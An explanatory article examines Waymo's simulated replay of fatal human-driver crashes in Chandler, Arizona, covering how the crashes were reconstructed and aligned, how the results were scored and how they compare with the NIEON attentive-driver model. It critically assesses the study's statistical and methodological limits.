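# Waymo's simulated replay of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

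## Why did Waymo replay fatal crashes, and which ones did it use?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In March 2021 it published a study of fatal crashes involving human drivers between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where it was already running a ride service. An engineering firm used police records to reconstruct how each party had moved, and Waymo then simulated the crashes with its own driving system in place of one of the human drivers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reported that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and that when it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of crashes and made another 10% less severe.

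All six authors (John Scanlon, Kristofer Kusano, Tom Daniel, Christopher Alderson, Alexander Ogle and Trent Victor) worked for Waymo, so the company was studying its own product. The journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* published a version under the same title in December 2021. In *Replaying real life*, the blog post announcing the results, Waymo said this was, to its knowledge, the first published study of how a driverless system handles situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes.

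The Waymo Driver is Waymo's name for the sensors and software that drive its cars with no human at the wheel. The system works only within its operating domain, the roads, speeds and conditions Waymo designed it for (the papers say "operational design domain", or ODD). Around Phoenix, according to Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, the domain included roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms. The ride service there, Waymo One, was still small. Waymo (2020) reported 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week early that year, of which 5 to 10% had nobody in the driver's seat. By the time of the crash study, members of the public in Chandler could hail a car with no Waymo employee in it.

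### Why not simply count deaths on the road?

Measuring directly whether a driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do takes a lot of driving, because deaths are very rare per mile. American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive before its record could be meaningfully compared with that rate.

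Their simplest case assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. Call the death rate per mile F. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Over a short distance a clean record is worth very little, because average human drivers would almost certainly have a clean record too. It becomes evidence once the distance is so long that a fleet with the human death rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time. That is the sense of "95% confidence" here, and it gives an equation to solve for n:

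(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. The required distance is therefore about 3 / F:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if there are no deaths along the way. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet was no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars, to show that a fleet is 20% less deadly, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

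*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compared RAND's estimates with those of Mobileye and Volvo, which also ran to billions of miles, and objected that all of them relied on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection is fair for some of the larger estimates. It is weaker for RAND's 11 billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than humans would have about 99 fatalities over that distance, enough for the approximation to work tolerably well. It doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, because the derivation above doesn't use that distribution.

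The benchmark is also weak because it is a national average over every kind of road and vehicle, including freeways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's cars in Chandler kept to roads of 45 mph or less. The right human rate for those roads could be higher or lower than 1.09, and the higher it is, the fewer miles would be required.

Even so, Waymo's mileage at the time provided almost no evidence about deaths. Schwall and colleagues reported 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, all with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over, and a further 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 came from simulating what the car would have done had the operator not intervened. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injury. The record is useful for studying minor crashes, but 6.1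 million miles is only about 2% of the 275 million, and average human drivers would cover that smaller distance without a death about 94% of the time. More mileage was not coming soon either. Waymo (2023) was still reporting on its first million miles without a human driver, and it reached 270 million only in mid-2026.

A more basic objection to the RAND approach is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except how far it has driven. A safety researcher made this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list. Nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence the developer already had grounds for. The Chandler study belongs with those earlier grounds, because Waymo was trying to learn about fatal crashes before its fleet had driven far enough to have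 any.

Researchers call this a prospective study because it estimates what a safety system will do before the system is in wide use. A retrospective study uses crash records from afterwards. Waymo describes the crash statistics it publishes today as "retrospective validation". Prospective studies can be done sooner and can concentrate on the rarest and worst events, but their results are only as reliable as their models.

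### Two roles, and two ways to stay out of a crash

Scanlon and colleagues gave each party in a crash one of two roles. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected action began the events that led to the crash. The responder is the road user who had to react. In their example, a driver wants to turn left across oncoming traffic that no signal stops. Others expect this driver to wait for a gap, so if the driver turns anyway and a crash follows, the turning driver is the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder.

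The labels "initiator" and "responder" are not findings of legal fault. A driver who turns in front of an oncoming car is the initiator because the turn was the first surprising move, even if the oncoming driver was well over the speed limit and the gap would have been long enough had they kept to it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an initiator's decision to turn may have depended on how fast the responder was going. They also always chose the initiator from the first two parties to collide, although a third road user who touched nobody can sometimes set off a crash. A pedestrian who walks into the road against the light is also an initiator, and a driver who drifts off an empty road is an initiator with no responder.

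Waymo put the Waymo Driver in the initiator's place to test whether it would have started the crash, and in the responder's place to test how well it copes with somebody else's mistake.

A driver in either role can avoid a crash in two ways. Conflict avoidance is ordinary careful driving that keeps an emergency from arising, such as leaving a safe gap, stopping at a red light, or slowing early when a car on a side road looks as though it may not stop. Collision avoidance is urgent braking or steering once an emergency has begun. To tell the two apart in the simulations, Scanlon and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as urgent if the car braked harder than 0.5 g (slowing by about 11 mph every second) or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. They took both limits from evasive manoeuvres that event data recorders had captured in real intersection crashes.

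The distinction comes from a method for judging driver aids that Najm and daSilva proposed in 2000. They split a safety system's benefit into how often the car gets into conflicts and how well it escapes them. Most later studies in this tradition looked at aids such as automatic braking or lane-departure prevention. Because a human drives those cars and the aid steps in only when a crash is close, researchers could focus mostly on the escape. A driverless system also controls the car before any conflict arises. Waymo simulated the initiators as well as the responders because a test that began at the emergency would miss anything the system did to prevent it.

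### From 107 crashes to 91 roles

Arizona's transportation department keeps a public table of every crash that police in the state report. Scanlon and colleagues used it to find 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 through 2017. Waymo explained that they stopped at 2017 because complete records take a long time to gather and might not have been available for later crashes. The team then asked the department, the state's public safety agency and the Chandler police for police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements, data recorder readouts and, in some cases, surveillance footage to help reconstruct each crash. They received usable material for 92 of the 107. They excluded one of those because the road at the site had changed too much, which left 91 crashes.

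Of the crashes, 26 were between cars or light trucks, 24 between a car and a motorcycle, 17 between a car and a pedestrian, 4 between a car and a cyclist, and 4 between a car and a heavy vehicle. The other 16 involved a single vehicle, which was a motorcycle in 5 cases.

Each simulation replaces one party, so the counts from here on are of parties, not crashes. Only the first two parties to collide in each crash were eligible. The 75 crashes with two parties supplied 150 and the 16 single-vehicle crashes supplied 16, for a total of 166. Two filters then reduced this total.

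| Step | Initiators | Responders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties in the 91 crashes | 90 | 76 | 166 |
| Not a car or light truck, or towing a trailer | −26 | −30 | −56 |
| No suitable map, or speed limit above 45 mph | −12 | −7 | −19 |
| Roles simulated | 52 | 39 | 91 |

(The first row has one initiator fewer than there were crashes, a small oddity in the published count.)

The first filter removed 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles and 2 passenger vehicles with trailers. Waymo's software drives a minivan, so simulating it in their place would make no sense. The second filter kept the simulations inside the operating domain. The road had to look much as it did on the day of the crash, the speed limit could not exceed 45 mph, and the vehicle had to be travelling from one lane on Waymo's map to another. This last condition mainly ruled out drivers who were turning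 into a private road or driveway.

This left 91 roles in 72 crashes. (It is a coincidence that 91 crashes also led to 91 roles.) Waymo ran 19 of the crashes twice, once from each side, and the other 53 from one side only. Intersection crashes account for 57 of the 91 roles, and pedestrian crashes, the next largest group, account for 16.

### A small sample from the right place

Most earlier prospective studies drew on large national crash databases, but a driverless car that works in one suburb will not meet the same mix of crashes as the whole country. In figures that Schwall and colleagues compiled, vehicles striking pedestrians or cyclists accounted for 41% of fatal collisions in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and Chandler, compared with 33% nationally. Cars that left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over accounted for 21% in the county and 27% nationally. Chandler also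 has a larger share of deaths in cross-traffic crashes than the rest of the Phoenix area. Researchers could reweight national data to resemble Chandler, but there is no agreed way to do so. Scanlon and colleagues instead used every fatal crash in the city, arguing that reweighting would introduce an unknown amount of error.

The set is small, so a kind of crash that makes up 1 in 100 of Chandler's fatal crashes would have roughly an even chance of not appearing among the 72. Scanlon and colleagues also warn that engineers who judged the system by these crashes alone might tune it to them, and they describe the set as a supplement to Waymo's much larger library of test scenarios. The set is also a looser match to the service area than their word "census" suggests. Fifteen of the 107 crashes were left out for lack of records, and those may or may not have resembled the rest. The service area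 covered only part of Chandler and included parts of other towns.

Some of the gaps result directly from the filters. Motorcycles were involved in 29 of the 91 crashes, but no simulation replaces a motorcyclist. Waymo excluded the five crashes in which a motorcyclist hit no other vehicle, and it could test only the car's side of collisions between motorcycles and cars. It didn't replace truck drivers either, and it left out crashes on roads faster than 45 mph, including freeways. The road was dry in every crash for which police recorded the surface condition. The study also omits crashes that were just as violent but that everyone survived, and whether someone dies in a bad crash can depend as much on the victim's age or health as on anything a driver did.

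## How is a different driver put into a crash that has already happened?

### From the police file to a reconstruction

The outside engineers who reconstructed the crashes had no reason to favour Waymo in their estimates, because they didn't know who the client was, how its driving system worked or that anyone planned to rerun the crashes with a different driver. For each crash they produced a single account of the moments before impact, with the path and speed of each party, the size and mass of the vehicles, the state of any traffic lights, and the movements of anyone else who had affected the outcome. They worked out the paths on scaled aerial photographs, which gave every position geographic coordinates.

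The quality of the evidence differed from crash to crash. Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for the last few seconds before an impact. Without a recorder or a nearby camera, an engineer has to work backwards from the aftermath. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on rebuilding crashes automatically from police reports, notes that these reports lack precise data on how the vehicles were moving beforehand, and that their descriptions of what happened are partial and often biased. The places where the vehicles struck each other and came to rest are firmer evidence, but they still leave some details uncertain. Scanlon and colleagues don't report how many of the Chandler crashes had recorder data, so a reader can't tell how many of the speeds were measured rather than estimated.

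### Inside the simulator

Waymo then loaded each reconstruction into its simulator. The simulator's three-dimensional map came from sensors on a Waymo car that had driven through the same places, and included the trees, poles and buildings that might block a driver's view. The team used landmarks in this map to line up the aerial photographs, and a person checked by eye that each crash played back correctly.

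The simulator holds the exact position of every road user, but the Waymo Driver receives only what its sensors could have detected. The simulated sensors have a limited range and field of view and take time to sweep the scene, and the software needs more time to confirm what they detect. The Waymo Driver therefore can't detect a car behind a building until the car comes into view. The simulations used the version of the driving software that Waymo intended for its ride service in February 2021.

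Waymo has compared this simulator with real driving, though mostly for one kind of crash. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo stages about 70 emergencies on a closed track, using soft dummies that the car can hit without harming anyone. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests did and if, in most cases, the simulated car is never behind the real one, meaning that it slowed no sooner.

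The track tests are good evidence for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but weaker evidence for crashes between two cars meeting at speed in an intersection. Those are the most common kind in the Chandler set, and nobody can safely stage them with a person in the car. Waymo also builds many of its routine test scenarios from sensor data recorded on a track or road, but for Chandler it had to generate all the sensor data artificially. Scanlon and colleagues say they validated the artificial data against real recordings.

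### Making the two cars meet

If a simulation only swaps one driver for another, a difference in speed alone can prevent the crash. Suppose a human driver doing 60 mph on a 45 mph road covers the last 200 metres before an intersection in 7.5 seconds and is hit there by a driver running a red light. The Waymo Driver keeps to 45 mph and needs 9.9 seconds to cover that distance. If it started from the same place at the same moment, it would still be 50 metres short of the intersection when the other car went through. The simulation would record an avoided crash even though the software hadn't reacted to the other car.

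Waymo's answer was alignment, which means setting the simulated car's start so that it would meet the other party as in the original crash if neither reacted. When the Waymo Driver replaced a responder, the procedure had six stages:

1. Load the reconstruction into the simulator.
2. Find where the human driver of the replaced car began to brake or swerve, if they did.
3. Work out how that car would have carried on if the other party had not been there. This removes the human's evasive action.
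4. Extend both parties' paths as if each were unaware of the other, and note where and when they would collide.
5. Run the Waymo Driver along the route with the other party absent, and shift its timing so that it reaches the collision point at the right moment. In the example, it would have to be 150 metres from the intersection when the human was 200 metres away.
6. Start the Waymo Driver far enough back that the other party is out of sensor range and the car has settled into normal driving. Then put the other party back and let the Waymo Driver respond as it would on the road. The other party holds its course whatever happens.

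Alignment changes the question slightly, from whether the system would have met the red-light runner to how it would handle the same emergency. A driver who had kept to 45 mph that day would have missed that particular red-light runner, but only by luck, and might have met another the next day. Alignment removes that luck but keeps the real advantage of driving more slowly, which is that the car needs less room to stop. Under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 25 metres from 45 mph and about 45 metres from 60 mph. Scanlon and colleagues devised this alignment procedure and note that researchers have not agreed on the best way to do it.

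Several kinds of crash needed a variation on this method. When a car drifted off an empty road, no other road user was involved, so the team matched the place and moment at which the drift began. When the Waymo Driver replaced a driver who had run a red light, it would stop at the light, so stage 5 could never bring it to the collision point. The team gave it a false green light while working out the timing, then restored the red light for the actual run.

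The timing of traffic lights was sometimes unknown or complicated. If the light had changed from red to green as the replaced car approached, the team made it green throughout, so that the Waymo Driver arrived at full speed and had less time to react. If the light had changed from green to amber at an unknown moment, they simulated the change at half-second intervals over the relevant period. If any simulation led to a collision, they reported the one with the highest injury risk.

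In some crashes the witnesses disagreed about who had run the red light. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues treated Waymo's car as the responder in these cases, according to their 2022 follow-up on the same crashes, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. This is the harder role, because an initiator can avoid the crash by stopping at the light. The rule may explain why the published count has 90 initiators for 91 crashes, since one crash with two responders would produce that total.

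### Scoring the result

A simulated crash counted as avoided if there was no collision, and as mitigated if there was a collision with a lower risk of serious injury than the original. It counted as unchanged if the angle and speeds were the same or nearly the same, and as exacerbated if the risk was higher. "Mitigated" required no minimum improvement, so it covers anything from a slightly less violent crash to a minor bump.

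When two vehicles collide, the team used a standard impact model to calculate how much each vehicle's velocity changes and the direction of the main force, since a blow to the side is more dangerous than an equal blow to the front. The team then used statistical curves based on American crash records to convert these two measurements into the probability that someone suffers an injury of level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the team used separate curves based largely on impact speed. The score for the crash is the highest risk to any party.

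Scanlon and colleagues scored the risk of serious injury rather than death, because death is too rare and depends too much on the victim to model well. The score reflects how people usually fare in a given kind of impact, so it can be low even when the real crash killed someone. One of the original Chandler crashes scored only 11%. The team gave Waymo's simulated car the same mass as the car it replaced and assumed the same seat belt use, so that the scores would reflect the driving and not the vehicle.

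Two runs of the same simulation can differ slightly, partly because the software's modules exchange messages in no fixed order. The team therefore ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result. No simulation ended in a crash on some runs but not on others, and in the mitigated crashes the injury risk barely varied between runs.

The agreement shows that the software behaves consistently when the inputs are the same, but not whether the inputs were right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the differences between simulated and real driving, says that repetition can reduce random variation but doesn't remove systematic modelling errors. If an engineer sets the other car's speed 10% too low, it will be 10% too low in all five runs.

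### Which way do the errors lean?

Some of the modelling choices put Waymo at a disadvantage. The most important is that the other party never reacts, although real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. By contrast, when Schwall and colleagues ran what-if simulations of Waymo's road tests, they used a model of human reactions to let another road user brake or swerve if the simulated car's new path led to an overlap with them. An unresponsive driver usually makes a crash harder to avoid, but not always, because a driver who panics and stops halfway through a turn may be harder to miss than one who keeps going.

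The rules for traffic lights and disputed red lights are also unfavorable to Waymo, as are the processing delays in the follow-up. Scanlon and colleagues set every software module's delay to its 95th percentile, which the module exceeds only one time in twenty, and all the modules are unlikely to be that slow at once. Counting the worst of five runs barely affected Waymo's results because the runs agreed.

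Other choices may have made the system look better than it is. The simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic, because the crash records seldom described it. Real traffic can hide a red-light runner from view or fill the lane that a car would need to swerve into, and a driver following behind may run into a car that brakes suddenly. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level. Real sensors might sometimes detect the other car a fifth of a second later than that, in which time a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. Scanlon and colleagues assume that the system's performance varies less than that of human drivers, who can be drunk or tired, but they didn't test how much it varies. They also didn't simulate hardware or software faults.

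Relying on a single reconstruction could make a crash look easier or harder to avoid than it was, and for responders this is probably the most serious weakness. Suppose a building hides the red-light runner until it is 50 metres from the collision point. If the reconstruction has the runner doing 40 mph, the Waymo Driver has 2.8 seconds to respond after the runner appears. If the true speed was 44 mph, it would have had only 2.5 seconds. A car at 45 mph covers about 5 metres in the extra time, roughly the length of Waymo's minivan, which could easily separate a near miss from a crash.

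This affects the initiator results much less. A car that stops at a red light avoids the crash whether the cross traffic is doing 40 mph or 44. But 21 of the 39 responder roles were in intersection crashes, where there is often little time or space to react. Scanlon and colleagues say that some of the intersection crashes the system avoided had "small spatiotemporal margins", meaning that the cars narrowly missed each other. They add that some of the mitigated crashes might have been avoidable under slightly different conditions. They don't give margins for individual crashes, so readers can't count how many of the avoided ones were close.

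Waymo's researchers point out that the system often escaped without hard braking or swerving, which suggests that it had room to spare and could have avoided the crash despite a moderate error. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same reconstructions. The researchers suggest that distraction may explain why the human responders failed to do something apparently so easy, but they also allow that the reconstructed paths may have been wrong, in which case the spare room may not have existed.

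### Varying the crash

The obvious remedy is to simulate many versions of each crash. If an engineer could only narrow a car's speed to between 38 and 46 mph, they could enter that range, along with ranges for its position and timing, and the simulator could draw hundreds of combinations from them. The result for each crash would be a percentage instead of a yes or no. For example, the system might avoid the crash in 94% of the versions that fit the evidence. A narrow escape would show up as a lower percentage. Combining the results from all the crashes would give a range for the overall result.

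Scanlon and colleagues describe this approach and cite earlier studies that used it, but leave it for future work because each crash has its own list of uncertain quantities and the number of combinations grows very quickly. They did something similar only with the half-second steps for amber lights. They also mention using a reconstruction as a "seed", changing the crash beyond what the evidence allows to see how similar events might unfold. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a driving system, but it is weaker evidence of whether the system would have avoided the original crash.

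In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started with 143 video-recorded crashes between passenger cars in China and concentrated on the most common type, in which one car runs into the back of another. The study described this type with four quantities: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing the observed range of each quantity into small steps gave 60,480 versions of the crash. A fifth quantity with ten possible values would have raised that to more than 600,000.

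Zhou put Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the rear car and ran 11,000 tests chosen by a search algorithm. The algorithm makes small changes to a scenario and keeps the more dangerous versions. It also occasionally keeps a safer one so that it doesn't get stuck testing similar scenarios. Apollo crashed in 23% of these tests, compared with 4.4% of 11,000 tests chosen at random.

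The guided search is better at finding failures, but its 23% figure mainly reflects how heavily it targeted them. The figure from random sampling is closer to what a study like Waymo's requires because it estimates how common crashes are across all 60,480 versions, but it treats every version as equally likely. To judge a particular crash in Chandler, Waymo would have to give more weight to the versions that best fit the evidence.

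*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) stays closer to individual crashes, generating 2,000 random variations of each reconstructed crash while keeping its basic geometry.

Waymo already varies speeds and other conditions in its routine testing. Kusano and colleagues report more than 13,000 scenarios for the launch of driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They describe the Chandler reconstructions as separate from that programme and say only that Waymo compared them with the scenarios it already had. The 2022 follow-up again used one reconstruction per crash. The engineering society SAE International published a version of that follow-up in April 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), which reports the same figures. No known Waymo study reruns the Chandler crashes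 with varied speeds, positions and timings.

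## What happened in the simulations, and would an attentive human have done as well?

When the Waymo Driver replaced the initiators, it avoided all 52 crashes without any urgent braking or steering. When it replaced the responders, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, mitigated 4 and left 3 unchanged. It made none of them worse. The results that Scanlon and colleagues reported in 2021 break down by type of crash as follows:

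| Type of crash | Initiator: avoided | Responder: avoided | Responder: mitigated | Responder: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | (no responders) | – | – |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

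(A caption in the published paper swaps the numbers of initiators and responders, and its discussion wrongly lists head-on crashes among those the system failed to avoid.)

### What did the initiator simulations test?

In 23 of the 52 initiator simulations, the Waymo Driver only had to stop at a red light or stay in its lane. Thirteen of the human drivers it replaced had run a red light, and ten had drifted out of their lane or lost control. A driverless car that failed at either task would not be fit for the road, so success here is weak evidence of skill. That success still matters for safety, because people died when human drivers failed at the same tasks.

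Another 24 of the human drivers had pulled out from a stop sign or turned left when the gap in traffic was too short, and two had failed to give way to a pedestrian. These cases are more demanding because the software had to judge how fast the other party was coming and whether there was time to go. But waiting always succeeds in this test, so a car that never turned left would have earned the same perfect score. Scanlon and colleagues don't report how long the Waymo Driver waited or which gaps it accepted.

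In two of the last three cases, the system had to stop behind a car waiting at a red light. In the other, a skateboarder was holding on to the back of the vehicle, and the Waymo Driver did not set off.

### Left turns and rear-end crashes

In all four mitigated crashes, another driver turned left across the path of Waymo's car as it went straight. The Waymo Driver avoided a crash in five of the nine simulations of this kind. It avoided all 12 of the other intersection crashes, 11 of which involved a driver running a red light.

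Warning time probably explains the difference. The software can often predict from a car's speed that it will run a red light, but a car about to turn left can look normal until it turns. Scanlon and colleagues say that in the four mitigated crashes the other driver turned at the last moment. No building or tree blocked the view, but the researchers couldn't rule out that other traffic did.

In the three unchanged crashes, another driver ran into the back of Waymo's car, which was stopped at a red light in one, pulling away on green in another and travelling at a steady speed in the third. The human drivers it replaced had behaved in much the same way, and neither they nor the software could have done much about the collisions. Excluding these three, the Waymo Driver avoided 32 of 36 crashes, or 89%.

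The pedestrian cases included nine people who crossed away from a crosswalk or against the light, and one who was jogging along a 45 mph road in the same direction as traffic. Two of the cyclists crossed the car's path without the right of way, and the third was riding the wrong way along a road the car was turning into. In the two head-on cases, the system braked to let one oncoming car pass in front of it and moved right within its lane to let the other pass.

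### Why "mitigated" doesn't mean "survived"

The Waymo Driver improved some of the four mitigated crashes much more than others. The speeds below are the replaced car's speeds at impact, and the risk is the highest risk of serious injury to anyone involved.

| Who turned left | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, Waymo Driver | Risk, original crash | Risk, simulated crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
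| Motorcyclist, from a side road | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| Oncoming car | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| Oncoming car | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| Oncoming car | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

In the third case, the Waymo Driver turned a violent crash into a fairly minor one. In the first, it hit a motorcyclist at 35 mph, with more than a one in three chance of serious injury. The second and fourth cases fall in between, but their reduced risks of serious injury, 12% and 13%, are still higher than the 11% calculated for the original third crash, which killed someone. The study therefore doesn't justify counting the four mitigated crashes as lives saved.

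### How smoothly did it avoid the others?

In its 2021 announcement, Waymo said that the system had avoided 82% of the responder crashes and that "in the vast majority of events" it had done so smoothly, without hard braking or an urgent evasive response. The figure in the paper is 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, or 62.5%, which is hardly a vast majority. The phrase would better fit all 91 simulations, since the system avoided a crash without an urgent manoeuvre in 72 of them (79%), but Waymo was describing only the responder simulations.

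"Smoothly" is also a generous description. Braking just below the paper's 0.5 g threshold for an urgent manoeuvre would stop a car travelling at 45 mph in a little over four seconds, which most passengers would notice.

### How precise is 82%?

The 82% figure is exact for these 39 simulations but only a rough forecast for similar crashes in future. Treating the 39 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 91%.

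The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look because the samples are small. A system that failed in 26% of pedestrian crashes like these would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding ten in a row, so ten successes out of ten don't rule out a failure rate that high. By the same standard, the failure rate could be as high as 63% for the three cyclists and about 6% for the 52 initiators. The initiator result is much more informative, though many of those simulations were easy.

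These limits allow only for the small number of crashes, not for errors in the reconstructions or the simulator.

### A human who never looks away

Doing better than the drivers in a set of fatal crashes is a low bar. Police reported that many of the Chandler drivers were impaired, and others may have been tired or looking at a phone. In their 2022 follow-up, Scanlon and colleagues therefore compared the Waymo Driver with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a computer model of a human driver who is never drunk or sleepy and is always looking in the right direction when an emergency begins. They acknowledge that no real driver is so consistent.

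The main difficulty in building such a model is deciding how quickly it should react. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a blog post about the research, explains that most earlier measurements of reaction time came from experiments in which people responded to a clear signal, such as a brake light. On a real road, it is often unclear when to start measuring. A fixed reaction time also tends to be too slow for sudden events and too fast for gradual ones.

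NIEON instead uses a method that Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo published in 2022, which treats a reaction as the result of surprise. A driver approaching an intersection expects an oncoming car to wait. When the car begins to turn, evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver decides to act. An analyst marks when the first surprising evidence appears and when it has become clear that the expectation was wrong. The time between these moments is the ramp-up time. The model's response time is a linear function of the ramp-up time, fitted to crashes and near-crashes in which real drivers had their eyes on the road. The model therefore reacts faster to a car that lurches across the road than to one that creeps out.

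Once NIEON reacts, its braking increases at 30 metres per second cubed until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes 0.28 seconds. The model can also swerve left or right while braking. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the field, calls it pioneering for including steering as well as braking.

A small difference in response time has a large effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead, and the driver can only brake:

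- If braking begins after 0.5 seconds, the car has already covered 10.1 metres. It covers another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, which leaves 19.5 metres of full braking. It hits the obstacle at about 13.5 mph.
- If braking begins after 1.0 second, only 9.4 metres of full braking remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 32 mph.

### The 16 emergencies

The comparison covers only the 16 responder simulations in which the Waymo Driver had to brake or steer urgently. In 20 of the other 23, it avoided a crash without urgent braking or steering, and the remaining 3 were the rear-end crashes.

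The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo Driver reduced the total serious-injury risk across all 16 by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. NIEON therefore left more than twice as much risk (16% against 7%).

Seven of the emergencies involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts, and both drivers avoided crashing in all of them. Their results differed only in the nine at intersections, where the Waymo Driver avoided five crashes and NIEON avoided three. All six of NIEON's crashes involved someone turning left across its path. In three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve by the time of impact, whereas the Waymo Driver had begun to act in all six. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the Waymo Driver's advantage mainly to reacting earlier.

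A gap of two crashes is too small to show that one driver avoids more crashes than the other. If they were equally good, the two cases where only one of them crashed would both favour the same driver half the time. The injury scores are stronger evidence. The Waymo Driver had the lower risk in all six cases where either of them crashed. If the drivers were equally good, either one would have the lower risk in all six only about 1 time in 32. The abstract's claim that the Waymo Driver's risk was lower in "every simulated event" is slightly too strong, because neither driver crashed in the other ten, so they tied.

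The Waymo results in this comparison describe the software of February 2021, so they don't show how Waymo's current software compares with a human. The 2022 paper took them from the 2021 study, and the figures haven't changed since, although the abstract republished in April 2026 describes the Waymo Driver as "currently deployed".

### What the comparison leaves out

NIEON takes over only when the emergency begins. Until then, the simulated car drives with the Waymo Driver's speed, position and caution. This isolates the quality of the emergency response, which Scanlon and colleagues wanted to measure. But it also means the study can't show how an attentive human would have done if they had been driving from the start.

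This arrangement could help or hurt NIEON. Many alert, sober people drive above the speed limit, so NIEON benefits from Waymo's slower approach. But a careful person might have slowed down where the Waymo Driver didn't. In one Chandler crash, the real driver was travelling just below the speed limit. The Waymo Driver approached at the limit, and NIEON, which was given the same speed, did not brake in time. NIEON's simulated crash carried a slightly higher injury risk than the real one.

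If the 20 crashes that Waymo's ordinary driving prevented are also counted for NIEON, it avoids 30 of the 36 avoidable responder crashes, compared with 32 for the Waymo Driver. So an alert human who took over Waymo's car at the start of each emergency would have avoided nearly as many crashes, but would have reduced injuries less. Most of the improvement over the original drivers therefore doesn't depend on faster-than-human reactions. It could come from how Waymo drove before the emergency, or from paying attention, which many of the original drivers may not have been doing. To separate the two, Scanlon and colleagues suggest starting NIEON from the original driver's speed and position, but they leave this for future work.

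NIEON also needs testing by people outside Waymo. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examined the "competent and careful" driver models in a United Nations regulation on automated driving. They concluded that the models need substantial improvement, partly because they don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is. NIEON was designed to address that weakness, so the finding doesn't directly apply to it. But the researchers also recommend checking any such model against real near-crashes, using several measures of safety, and no independent group is known to have done this for NIEON.

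### From research benchmark to pass mark

Waymo (2022) said that comparisons with the NIEON model had helped it decide when to remove the human behind the wheel in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and that it continued to use them to assess new software. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo makes the benchmark in these tests more or less demanding by adjusting the model's response time. A shorter time is roughly like comparing the system with a faster-reacting percentile of the human population. Whether the system counts as "better than an attentive human" therefore depends partly on the response time Waymo chooses.

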